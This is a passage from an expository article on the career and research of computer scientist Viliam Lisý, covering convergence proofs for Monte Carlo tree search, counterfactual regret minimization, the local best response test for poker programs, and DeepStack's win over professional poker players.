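# The career and research of game theorist Viliam Lisý

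## Doctoral research in Prague, up to 2014

Viliam Lisý is a computer scientist at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), where he leads the game theory group of the Artificial Intelligence Center. He designs algorithms for games in which players must act without knowing everything that has happened, and applies them to problems such as network security. His best-known work is DeepStack, a program he wrote with colleagues in Canada and Prague, which beat professional poker players in 2016.

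### Education and early papers

Lisý's faculty profile at the Czech Technical University in Prague, *doc. Mgr. Viliam Lisý, MSc., Ph.D*, lists two master's-level titles, Mgr. and MSc., besides his doctorate, but not the universities that awarded them. Its publication list starts in 2008. Lisý wrote two of the early papers, from 2009 and 2010, with Egon van den Broek and three others, on recognizing human emotions from biosignals (physiological measurements such as heart rate). Most of the other early papers concern adversarial planning, which is how a program should choose a sequence of actions while opponents plan against it. With Branislav Bošanský, Michal Jakob and Michal Pěchouček, he worked on searching complicated games using the goals that players pursue. Some of the work was applied, including a 2011 Czech-language paper on using agent simulation against Somali pirates.

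Lisý did this work at CTU's Agent Technology Center. Pěchouček supervised the doctorate and Jakob was specialist advisor. In his doctoral thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Imperfect-Information Games* (2014), Lisý thanks Bošanský as a colleague he could always discuss new ideas with, and names Marc Lanctot, Christopher Kiekintveld and Vojtěch Kovařík as collaborators who taught him a lot. He also thanks Katia Sycara and Roie Zivan for the chance to do research at foreign universities, which he does not name. Lisý, Sycara, Zivan and Pěchouček had published a paper in 2010 on deception in networks of mobile sensing agents.

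The Czech Science Foundation and CTU's grant agency funded part of the research. The thesis also acknowledges one grant from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and one from the US Army.

### Why good play can be random

A game has imperfect information when a player must act without knowing some earlier or simultaneous events. Rock-paper-scissors is one of the smallest examples. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. One player can secretly choose first without changing the game, as long as the second player cannot tell which of the three choices the first has made. Those three indistinguishable situations form an information set.

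A player who always chooses rock loses 1 per round to an opponent who notices and plays paper. A player who only favours rock loses less, but still loses on average. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses than equilibrium play would against an opponent who responds perfectly. Exploitability is zero only when the player chooses each action one third of the time, because every reply then wins, ties and loses equally often. If both players do this, neither can gain by deviating alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

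In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does, but it does not necessarily exploit bad play. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is zero, a player who chooses each move with probability one third only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

Players can find such strategies by learning from regret, which is how much more they would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. Regret matching, a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. Suppose a player starts by choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is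 2 better. The regrets are now 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3 and never rock. If the player then plays scissors and loses to rock, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

These probabilities may fluctuate for a long time, but their average over all rounds settles down. If both players' average regret in a repeated zero-sum game falls below a small number ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

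### Monte Carlo tree search and the problem of the thesis

A program cannot write down a strategy for every situation in a large game. Lisý cites a version of no-limit Texas hold'em, used in the computer poker competition, that has more than 10<sup>165</sup> possible endings. One approach is to design a smaller abstract game, compute a strategy for it over weeks of computation, and look up moves in that strategy during the match. The thesis instead uses online search, in which the program computes only the relevant part of the strategy during play.

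Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method of this kind. It keeps a small tree of positions in memory, beginning with just the current one, and repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, it moves down the stored tree, choosing actions by the statistics that earlier simulations left there.
2. Expansion: on leaving the stored tree, it adds a new position, usually just one.
3. Simulation: it plays the game out from there, typically with random moves.
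4. Backpropagation: it sends the result back up the path and updates the statistics of every position visited.

The usual selection rule, UCT, adds a bonus to each action's average result so far and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the program tries the action more often. The total is x̄ + C√(ln n / n<sub>a</sub>), where x̄ is the average, n counts visits to the position, n<sub>a</sub> counts uses of the action, and C sets how much the program explores. In games without hidden information, UCT converges on optimal play, and programs using it had already reached expert level at Go.

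UCT can fail to find the equilibrium when information is hidden. Lisý gives an example with two actions per player, where the first player's payoffs are 0 and 1 in the top row and −1 and 0 in the bottom row. Both players should always take their first action. But if both run UCT and break ties by choosing the first action on the list, they both play action one and get 0, then both play action two and get 0, and keep alternating. They never try the pairs of actions with nonzero payoffs, so they never learn that the first action is better, and each plays both actions half the time. Breaking ties at random solves the problem in this game, but other researchers had shown in 2009 that UCT also misses the equilibrium in a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs.

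Researchers had been adapting Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to imperfect-information games for years, mostly by analogy with chess-like games. No one had shown that any of the resulting methods would converge on optimal play, even with unlimited time, and Lisý's thesis addressed this gap.

### The convergence proof

The first result concerned simultaneous-move games, which have the mildest form of hidden information. Both players know the current position, choose their moves at the same time, and then see what the other chose. Each position is therefore like a round of rock-paper-scissors, except that its payoffs are the values of the positions that may follow.

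Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, asked what a selection rule must satisfy for MCTS to reach equilibrium in such games. Lanctot and Bošanský were the other two authors. Their answer rests on Hannan consistency. Let i<sub>s</sub> and j<sub>s</sub> be the actions of the player and the opponent in round s, and a(i, j) the player's payoff. The average regret after t rounds is

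r(t) = (1/t) · [ max<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> a(i, j<sub>s</sub>) − Σ<sub>s</sub> a(i<sub>s</sub>, j<sub>s</sub>) ].

A rule is ε-Hannan consistent if, against any opponent, the following holds with probability 1: for any number greater than ε, r(t) eventually stays below it. Regret matching meets this condition, as does Exp3, which weights each action by the exponential of its estimated total reward. UCT does not, because it is deterministic, so an opponent can predict its choices and make it lose every time.

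Theorists already knew that two Hannan-consistent players approach equilibrium when they play a single round repeatedly. A tree of several rounds is harder to analyse. The payoffs at the bottom are fixed, but one level up, the payoff of a pair of actions is whatever the latest simulation below returned, which depends on players who are still learning and exploring. Lisý and colleagues therefore had each position return the average of all its results so far instead of the latest one. This average settles near the position's true value, so the level above amounts to an ordinary game whose payoffs contain a small, bounded error. They proved that if the payoffs are off by at most cε, the average result of Hannan-consistent players ends up within (c + 1)ε of the correct value. By induction, the error grows by one ε per level up to the root.

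By the theorem, the average strategies in a game with D levels eventually form a (2D² + δ)ε-Nash equilibrium for any δ > 0, provided that the selection rule keeps choosing every pair of actions. The approximation holds from every position in the game, including those that good players would never reach. If ε is zero, the strategies come arbitrarily close to an exact equilibrium.

This guarantee is weak in practice. It gives no rate of convergence, and programs tend to explore at a constant rate, which keeps ε above zero. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.1, the term 2D²ε is 0.8 for a game of two levels. For three levels it is 1.8, which is more than the entire range of payoffs. Lisý conceded in the thesis that the bound guarantees practically nothing by depth seven. He suspected that it was too pessimistic, because errors in the worst games he could construct grew in proportion to D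 rather than D².

The paper's experiments suggest that averaging helped with the proof more than it helped the algorithm perform. Lisý and colleagues ran regret matching with and without averaging on randomly generated games, using 100 games with 100 runs per setting. Both versions approached equilibrium, but the averaged one was slightly slower throughout. They then searched every game with two levels, two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a case where averaging helped, and found none when they used enough runs.

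### When the guarantee fails

The proof does not extend to ordinary MCTS, which does not use the averages. Kovařík and Lisý (2018) showed this in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* by building a game in which play converges to something far from equilibrium even though every selection rule is Hannan consistent.

In this small game, the first player chooses X or Y. X ends the game with a payoff of 0, and Y leads to matching pennies, a guessing game that the first player wins half the time for a payoff of 1. Y is always the right choice, so the game is worth 1/2. If the first player cycles through Y, X, X, Y while the results of matching pennies alternate between 1 and 0, the payoffs are 1, 0, 0, 0, which average 1/4.

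The player's regret is zero even though the player is losing half the value of the game. Regret depends on what Y would have earned in each of the four rounds. In the first round it earned 1. The next result in matching pennies is a 0, but the player chooses X in the second and third rounds, so matching pennies isn't played and the same 0 remains the next result until the player gets it in the fourth. Each 0 is therefore counted three times and each 1 only once, which makes Y's average 1/4, exactly what the player is getting.

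A rule that repeats a cycle whatever the opponent does would not be Hannan consistent against other opponents. Kovařík and Lisý therefore let the players follow the cycle while randomly checking each other, and switch to a safe algorithm if anyone deviates. Averaging rules out this cycle, because the mean result of matching pennies is 1/2 however the visits are timed. Y therefore looks worth 1/2, and a Hannan-consistent player has to choose it almost always.

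The counterexample therefore does not contradict the 2013 theorem, but shows that some extra condition is necessary. The later paper also improves the algorithm. In the 2013 version, each level passed up averages of averages. The new version uses averages to choose actions at each position but also passes the raw results upward, which is closer to common practice and converges faster. The new bound, 2D(D + 1)ε, is slightly larger than the old bound of 2D²ε, but unlike the old one, it agrees with the 4ε that the 2013 paper derived for a single round.

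To explain why ordinary MCTS works so well without averaging, Kovařík and Lisý define a property called unbiased payoff observations, which roughly rules out the kind of synchronised timing that the counterexample relies on. They prove that a Hannan-consistent rule with this property converges without averages. Their evidence that regret matching and Exp3 have the property is experimental, so the case for the standard algorithm remains partly empirical.

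### Convergence against winning

The thesis contains two more algorithms with convergence guarantees, both versions of Online Outcome Sampling, which adapts the poker method counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to search during play. Lisý compared this approach with MCTS using UCT, Exp3 and regret matching on five simultaneous-move games:

- Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids
- Oshi-Zumo, in which players bid coins to push a wrestler off a board
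- Tron, where players leave walls behind them and try not to crash
- a pursuit-evasion game on a grid
- randomly generated games

On small versions he ran each algorithm for up to 500 seconds and measured how exploitable its strategy was. On large versions he had the algorithms play each other with one or five seconds per move, in most cases for at least 1,000 matches per pairing.

In the small games, Online Outcome Sampling came closest to equilibrium every time. In Oshi-Zumo with ten coins, the combined exploitability of its strategies for the two players was 0.41 after 500 seconds, compared with slightly over 1 for regret matching, 1.50 for UCT and 1.88 for Exp3. In small Tron, its exploitability came very close to zero, while UCT's stayed at 0.68. In the large games, the order was reversed. The table gives the share of matches each MCTS variant won against Online Outcome Sampling with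 one second per move, with margins of error of up to three percentage points.

| Large game | UCT | Exp3 | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 53.9% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins | 53.8% | 47.3% | 73.1% |
| Random games | 57.1% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Tron, 13 × 13 board | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.9% |

Part of the explanation is that exploitability measures how a strategy performs against the worst possible opponent, and no such opponent entered the tournament. UCT can have a serious weakness that none of its rivals exploits. Even on the small Tron board, where UCT was far from equilibrium, it won slightly more often than Online Outcome Sampling.

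The other part is time. In a large game, one second of search covers only a tiny fraction of the tree, so a guarantee about the long run is of little use for choosing the next move. In Tron, regret matching built a deeper tree than Online Outcome Sampling, with a mean depth of 26.3 moves against 17.7. But UCT reached only 15.1 and still won, so depth alone does not explain the results. Lisý points to variance as a further cause. Online Outcome Sampling corrects for rarely sampled lines of play by giving them very large weights, which make its estimates unstable when there are few samples. Exploring less to get a deeper tree makes this problem worse.

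Small changes in the set-up could also alter the algorithms' ranking. When Lisý replaced random playouts in Oshi-Zumo with a hand-written formula for judging positions, UCT became the strongest algorithm. Regret matching was the most reliable overall.

### Fully hidden information

The thesis abstract refers to four games with fully imperfect information. Lisý tests three of them in the chapter on abstract games: a version of Goofspiel in which players learn who won each bid but not which cards were played, a simplified poker, and phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks. The fourth is presumably the pursuit problem described below.

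The comparison here was with information set MCTS, which pools statistics over all the states a player cannot tell apart. With UCT, this method tended to get worse with more computing time. In six-card Goofspiel, its exploitability fell at first, but never below 0.84, and then rose again. Regret matching reached 0.27 after 500 seconds, and Online Outcome Sampling did even better. The familiar reversal appeared in the 13-card game, where Online Outcome Sampling won only 20 to 25 percent of its matches as first player against the MCTS variants.

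Lisý also changed how the search handles uncertainty in the middle of a match. Earlier versions assumed that all the states a player could be in were equally likely. His version estimates their probabilities from how often the opponent chose the relevant actions during the search. In six-card Goofspiel, Exp3 moving first won 75.7 percent of its matches against regret matching without these estimates and 50.4 percent with them, about what one expects from sound play in a balanced game. In the small poker game, however, the estimates made both Exp3 and regret matching more exploitable, because after a short search the estimated probabilities were worse than equal ones.

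The last chapter before the conclusion applies these methods to a robotics problem. A team of pursuers tries to keep an evader in sight on a map. When they lose sight of it, they know only the set of places where it could be, and they try to keep that set small. With two pursuers on a simple grid and a limit of 100 moves, such a game has more than 10<sup>180</sup> endings. Lisý tested three search algorithms in a simulator from the Agent Technology Center, on maps that included a real urban area and an artificial maze. The MCTS methods outperformed the best earlier algorithm for the problem.

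The evader did better by searching the full game, using estimates of where the pursuers might be. The pursuers have many more moves to consider, and their mistakes are more serious because a lost evader is hard to find again. They did better with a simpler search that follows only their own observations and uses a rough model of the evader, although this search cannot in general find an optimal strategy.

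## The University of Alberta and DeepStack, 2014 to 2017

### The stay in Alberta

After his doctorate, Lisý went to Canada as a postdoctoral researcher with Michael Bowling, who led the Computer Poker Research Group at the University of Alberta. Lisý says in Charles University's Czech press release on DeepStack, *Umělá inteligence porazila pokerové profesionály* (2017), that Bowling offered him the position and that the decision was easy because the group was among the most influential in computational game theory.

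The press release doesn't date his stay in Alberta, but the affiliations on his papers narrow down the dates. *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015), a conference paper from May of that year, lists only CTU. *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games* (Lisý, Davis and Bowling, 2016) lists only Alberta, and his two poker papers from the following winter list both. According to the press release, he was already in Alberta when DeepStack's two lead authors joined the team, which worked on the program for almost a year before the match in late 2016. He therefore probably arrived in 2015. By May 2017 he was lecturing at CTU, where he presented the slides *Learning in extensive form games*.

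The group had worked on poker since 1996. In 2008, its program Polaris beat top players at heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, the group published Cepheus, which essentially solved the game. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) lists both as earlier successes in its 2017 release *Skill Trumps Luck*.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Regret matching, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, handles a single decision. A poker strategy has to cover every information set, and there are far too many complete strategies to keep a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich, Bowling and two colleagues published in 2008, keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set instead. The program plays against itself, and every iteration has four steps:

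1. It computes the counterfactual value of each information set, which is what the player could expect there after deliberately playing to reach it, while the opponent and the cards behaved as usual.
2. For each action, it computes how much that value would change if the player always chose the action there, and adds the difference to the action's running total.
3. It sets the next strategy from these totals by regret matching.
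4. It adds the current strategy to an average, weighted by how likely the player's own choices were to lead there.

In symbols, the counterfactual value of information set I for player i is

v<sub>i</sub>(I) = Σ π<sub>−i</sub>(h) · π(h, z) · u<sub>i</sub>(z).

The sum runs over the states h in I and the endings z that can follow them. π<sub>−i</sub>(h) is the probability that the opponent's choices and chance lead to h, π(h, z) is the probability of continuing from h to z, and u<sub>i</sub>(z) is the payoff.

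In a game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, both players put in one chip and may bet one more. A player holding the queen faces a bet from an opponent who was equally likely to be dealt the jack or the king, always bets the king, and currently bets the jack half the time. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Leaving out the constant chance of holding the queen, calling is worth ¼ · 2 − ½ · 2 = −0.5 and folding is worth −(¼ + ½) = −0.75. If the player currently calls half the time, the information set is worth −0.625, so the regret for calling rises by 0.125 and the regret for folding falls by the same amount. The player starts to call more, which makes bluffing with the jack less profitable, and the opponent's regrets then lower the bluffing rate. When the opponent bets the jack one time in three, calling and folding are both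 worth −2/3.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low at every information set also keeps it low for the whole game, so the average strategies again approach equilibrium.

### Online Outcome Sampling

Each iteration of plain CFR covers the entire game, which is too slow for a program that must choose a move in seconds. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues had published a sampling version in 2009. In one form, outcome sampling, each iteration plays through a single line of the game and updates only the information sets along it. Dividing each update by the probability of sampling that line keeps the estimates correct on average.

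Online Outcome Sampling, the algorithm from the 2015 paper and Lisý's thesis, turns this into a search method. It builds its tree gradually, as MCTS does, and during a match it steers most simulations towards situations consistent with what has happened so far.

It cannot simply start its simulations from the current position, because good play there may depend on things that can no longer happen. Lisý and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as non-locality, with a small game. Chance picks heads or tails, and the first player chooses left or right without knowing the result. On heads, the game then ends, and the first player gets 1 for left and 0 for right. On tails, the second player also chooses left or right, without seeing the first player's choice, and the first player gets 3 if the choices match and 0 if they don't.

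A search that begins on tails treats the position as a symmetrical guessing game, so its solution is for the second player to choose left half the time. But the first player could then average 1.25 by always choosing left. The second player should choose left only one third of the time, which holds the first player to an average of 1 whatever the first player does. This proportion depends on what left pays on heads, even though the coin has landed on tails. If left paid 2 on heads instead of 1, the second player should choose left one sixth of the time.

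Online Outcome Sampling avoids the error by starting every simulation at the beginning of the game. With probability δ it forces the simulation towards the current situation, and otherwise it samples freely. Lisý and colleagues showed that the strategy converges to equilibrium as long as δ is below 1 and the algorithm keeps exploring.

Targeting also required a correction to the weights. If 1,000 of the first million simulations reach a position, each gets a weight of 1,000 there. Once the match arrives at that position, half of the next million simulations may reach it, each with a weight of only 2. The 1,000 early simulations, whose estimates are rough, would then count as much in total as the 500,000 later ones, so the algorithm scales up the later updates.

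In tests on small versions of Goofspiel, poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, more time per move generally brought the algorithm closer to equilibrium. The exception was Liar's Dice with δ set to 1, where it sampled only situations that were still possible in the match. In matches of Liar's Dice with two dice each and one second per move, the algorithm lost to MCTS with UCT from both positions. With five seconds and more exploration, it beat UCT and tied with regret matching. In the small poker game, it lost to both UCT and regret matching.

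### Local best response

The group's next target was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards follow in three stages called the flop (three cards), the turn (one) and the river (one). The players bet before the flop and after each stage. They can bet any amount up to their whole stack, which is 200 big blinds in the version researchers use. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before the cards are dealt. Researchers measure winning rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). Professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

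This game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so nobody can compute a strategy's exploitability exactly. The best programs relied on simplified versions of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Designers compared the programs by having them play each other, but this shows only which program is stronger against a given set of opponents.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed a test called local best response (LBR), which requires little computation. LBR plays ordinary poker against a program, but it can look up how the program would act with any hand. It tracks the program's range, the probability that the program holds each possible pair of cards. All pairs start equally likely. After each of the program's actions, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that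 the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results to sum to one.

To choose its own action, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. If calling costs c chips and LBR would win at the end with probability w, then

value of calling = w · pot − (1 − w) · c.

If it raises by a, the program folds with probability f, and LBR wins with probability w′ against the hands that remain:

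value of raising = f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)].

Suppose the pot is 10, there is no bet to call, and LBR would win 40 percent of the time. Checking is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time, and LBR wins 30 percent of the time when the program calls, betting is worth 5 + ½ · (6 − 7) = 4.5. LBR therefore bets, although it usually loses when called.

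LBR plays by the rules, so it can never win more on average than a perfect opponent would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. The bound can be loose because LBR is greedy. Against a program that always calls, a perfect opponent wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the cards and then betting everything when ahead. LBR went all in too early and won 34 when it could bet from the start, but it won 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet.

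Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean, Alberta's entry in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The winning team could not support the evaluation before the deadline. A fifth program, "Full Cards", did not group hands but used only a few bet sizes, and it played with stacks of 100 big blinds. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with margins of error of up to about 150.

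| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Yet in 2016, fewer than 24 mbb/g had separated the top three programs in each of their matches. Most of these losses came from grouping hands, since LBR won nearly as much with bets that the programs' abstract games already included.

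The test can underestimate how much a program can lose. LBR lost 536 mbb/g to Full Cards when limited to the program's own bet sizes, although a true best response using the same bets would have won 90. With other bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling concluded that approaching equilibrium in the full game would probably require a substantially different kind of program.

### Continual re-solving

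DeepStack was such a program. Its two lead authors, Matej Moravčík and Martin Schmid, were doctoral students at Charles University in Prague. In Charles University's *Big hand of artificial intelligence* (2018), they recall entering their first poker program in the 2013 competition and gaining experience with neural networks at IBM. Bowling met them at a conference in Montreal and invited them to Canada for a year.

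Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program that stores no complete strategy. Whenever it must act, it computes a strategy for the rest of the hand, uses it for one action and discards it. This is difficult because of non-locality: a strategy that looks good from the current position may invite the opponent to play differently earlier on. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Bowling had shown in 2014 that a program can safely reconstruct a strategy partway through a game if it remembers two things. DeepStack applies this at every decision and carries both forward:

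- Its own range, which is the probability that it would hold each possible hand after playing as it has.
- The opponent's counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent might hold. Each is a limit on how much the opponent may expect to win from here with that hand.

The coin-toss game shows how the values help. At equilibrium, the first player can expect 1 on tails after choosing left and 2 after choosing right. Suppose the second player remembers these values as upper limits and chooses left with probability p. The first player can then expect 3p and 3(1 − p), and only p = 1/3 keeps both within their limits. The second player therefore recovers the correct strategy without looking at heads again.

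DeepStack enforces the limits by solving a modified game in which the opponent, for each hand, can take the stored value and stop or play on. CFR then finds a strategy that leaves the opponent as little as possible to gain by playing on. In his lecture slides on the program, Lisý (2018) explains that safe re-solving leaves the opponent no incentive to change the earlier part of their strategy.

After its own action, DeepStack replaces the opponent's values with the ones just computed for that action and updates its own range by Bayes' rule. When new public cards appear, it uses the values it had computed for those cards and removes hands that are now impossible from its range. After the opponent acts, it changes neither the values nor the range. DeepStack therefore never has to translate an unfamiliar bet into the nearest familiar one, which was the weakness LBR had exposed in Full Cards.

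### Looking ahead with neural networks

Solving to the end of the hand at every decision would still take far too long, so DeepStack usually looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. A chess program can stop at a certain depth and assign the position a single value, but in poker the value of a hand depends on what both players are likely to hold, which changes with every iteration of CFR. On each iteration, DeepStack therefore runs neural networks that take the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and return a value for every possible hand of each player.

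The depth limit reduces the problem from 10<sup>160</sup> decision points to at most 10<sup>17</sup>. DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, going all in and two or three other bets, which leaves about 10<sup>7</sup>. One graphics card can solve a problem of that size in under five seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks in reverse order of play, without using any hands played by humans. For the turn network, they generated 10 million random situations after the fourth public card and solved them with a version of CFR, which took more than 175 processor-core years. For the flop network, they generated a million situations after the third card and solved them with DeepStack's own limited lookahead, using the finished turn network to estimate values beyond the lookahead's limit. They trained a smaller network for the opening round to estimate the average of the flop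 network's values over all 22,100 possible flops. The random situations included ranges that good players would never have, because CFR produces such ranges while working towards a solution.

The main networks each had seven hidden layers of 500 units. A final step made their outputs zero-sum by subtracting half of any imbalance from each player's values. On situations not used in training, the average error was 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network, using a measure that reduces the weight of large errors.

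Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the networks' error is below ε and DeepStack runs T iterations of CFR per decision, its exploitability stays below k<sub>1</sub>ε + k<sub>2</sub>/√T, where the constants depend on the game. This guarantee does not apply to the program that played the professionals because, as they acknowledge, it considered only a few bets. They also had it store the values from its play against itself instead of the best-response values that the proof requires, because the self-play values had worked better in preliminary tests on smaller games.

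### The match against professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 players from 17 countries, all of whom described themselves as professionals when they registered. Each had four weeks between 7 November and 12 December 2016 to play 3,000 hands online. The top three players won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 220. Luck causes most of that uncertainty, and the team reduced it with AIVAT, a method that Burch, Schmid, Moravčík and Bowling had developed. For each card dealt, AIVAT estimates how much the card changed the players' expected winnings and subtracts that change. It does the same for DeepStack's random choices, whose probabilities are known. These changes average out to zero, so subtracting them introduces no bias even if the estimates are poor. The adjusted result was 486 mbb/g,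 with a margin of error of 40. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, so without it the team would have needed about 44 times as many hands for the same precision.

Only 11 players finished their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the 11, Martin Sturc, finished ahead by 515 mbb/g in chips, but the AIVAT estimate, which reduces the effect of luck, was a loss of 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 119.

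Fifteen players stopped before 500 hands, too few to judge their individual results. The eleven who finished played almost three quarters of all hands and lost 394 mbb/g on average. The rest must have lost about 740 mbb/g, so the players who dropped out raised DeepStack's overall win rate. Even 394 mbb/g is nearly eight times the margin professionals consider sizable.

DeepStack was much better than these opponents under these conditions, but the match doesn't show how close the program was to equilibrium. Some players had several games open at once, and 3,000 hands gave them little time to find a weakness.

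LBR tested that question more directly. In the three settings in the table above, it lost 428, 383 and 775 mbb/g to DeepStack. It lost 602 mbb/g in a fourth setting, designed to attack play on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. This is strong evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws of the older programs, since the same 56 bet sizes had exposed flaws in all of those programs. But a program can be exploitable by any amount and still have a lower bound of zero, and LBR had also lost to Full Cards before it tried the right bets. Moravčík and colleagues say only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

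### Lisý's part and the place of the result

Lisý is the fourth of ten authors. The paper lists Moravčík and Schmid as equal contributors and Bowling as the corresponding author, but it does not specify what the others contributed. Lisý's best-documented contribution is to the evaluation, because LBR comes from his paper with Bowling. In the abstract of a 2019 talk in Prague, *Learning to play large imperfect-information games*, he refers to "the algorithm we developed for DeepStack" and says he will explain how the team overcame the problems of evaluating it. He describes this as joint work and does not say which components he worked on.

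A single Czech Science Foundation grant partly funded both Online Outcome Sampling and LBR. DeepStack had support from IBM, Canadian and Albertan research funders, and Charles University.

In January 2017, before the DeepStack paper appeared in *Science*, Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. It used an abstract game early in each hand and a separately developed form of re-solving near the end. Brown also co-created Pluribus, which, according to his biography for the talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, was the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker with more than two players.

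## Leading the game theory group in Prague, 2018 to 2026

### Position, students and grants

After DeepStack, Lisý set out to extend its method, continual re-solving, from poker to other games. On his page at the Czech Technical University in Prague's Artificial Intelligence Center, he calls himself an assistant professor leading the game theory group. The university gives him the title "doc.", which corresponds to associate professor, so the page is probably out of date.

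Czech academics earn that title through habilitation, which requires a further thesis, a lecture and a defence. Lisý's thesis, *Learning to Play Large Sequential Games*, dates from 2019, and he defended it online on 11 November 2020. The scientific council of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering voted 22 to 1 to approve the proposal to appoint him, according to its minutes, FEL ČVUT's *Zápis č. 2 ze zasedání Vědecké rady Fakulty elektrotechnické ČVUT v Praze* (2020).

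Lisý teaches functional and logic programming, two introductory courses on artificial intelligence, and advanced computational game theory. The Czech Technical University in Prague lists him as the supervisor of three doctoral students. Ondřej Kubíček works on reinforcement learning in large games, David Milec on opponents who are not fully rational, and Michal Šustr on algorithms for large zero-sum games. Lisý also continued older collaborations. Bošanský co-wrote nine of the 24 papers in ML Anthology's *Lisý, Viliam*, a list of Lisý's publications at machine learning and AI venues.

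The Czech Science Foundation has funded much of this work. From 2018 to 2020, Lisý led a project on online methods for solving imperfect-information games. A program that computes its strategy during play may act differently each time the same situation arises, so there may be no fixed strategy whose exploitability one could calculate. One paper from the project, listed in Starfos, a database of publicly funded Czech research, therefore defines what it means for such an algorithm to be sound over repeated games, and uses the definition to examine the worst-case guarantees of earlier algorithms.

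A second grant, listed in Starfos as *Algorithms for Playing Massive Imperfect-Information Games*, brought the faculty 9.7 million Czech crowns from 2022 to 2024. Lisý's current grant, "Advancing Large Language Model Agents through Game Playing", runs from 2025 to 2027, according to FEL ČVUT's *Grants*. Three of his recent papers acknowledge it, but their experiments use board, card and dice games, not language models.

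### Separating public from private information

Poker is unusually convenient for continual re-solving. On a page recruiting researchers for this work, Lisý gives three reasons: all the players' actions are public, the number of possible hidden states stays constant, and the game divides naturally into rounds. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players cannot see each other's pieces, has none of these properties. A player learns that the opponent tried an illegal move, but not which one, and the number of possible positions grows exponentially. That growth makes it much harder to do what DeepStack did in poker, where its networks took a probability for every possible hand as input.

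The standard model of a game, a tree of possible events with information sets marked on it, was also a problem because it need not specify what a player knows while someone else is moving, or which facts all players know they share. In poker, a programmer can see that the bets and the cards on the table are public, but an algorithm meant for any game needs this information in the model itself.

Kovařík, Schmid, Burch, Bowling and Lisý proposed a model called the factored-observation stochastic game in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2022). After every step, all players receive the same public observation, and each player also receives a private one. All histories with the same sequence of public observations form a public state, which represents what a spectator who saw only the public events would know. Each of a player's information sets is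 a subset of a public state.

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) uses a game of Battleships to show why search needs public states. Near the end of the game, each player has one ship left, and the shots so far leave two possible positions for each ship, which makes four possible states. Each player knows where their own ship is and can therefore rule out two of the four.

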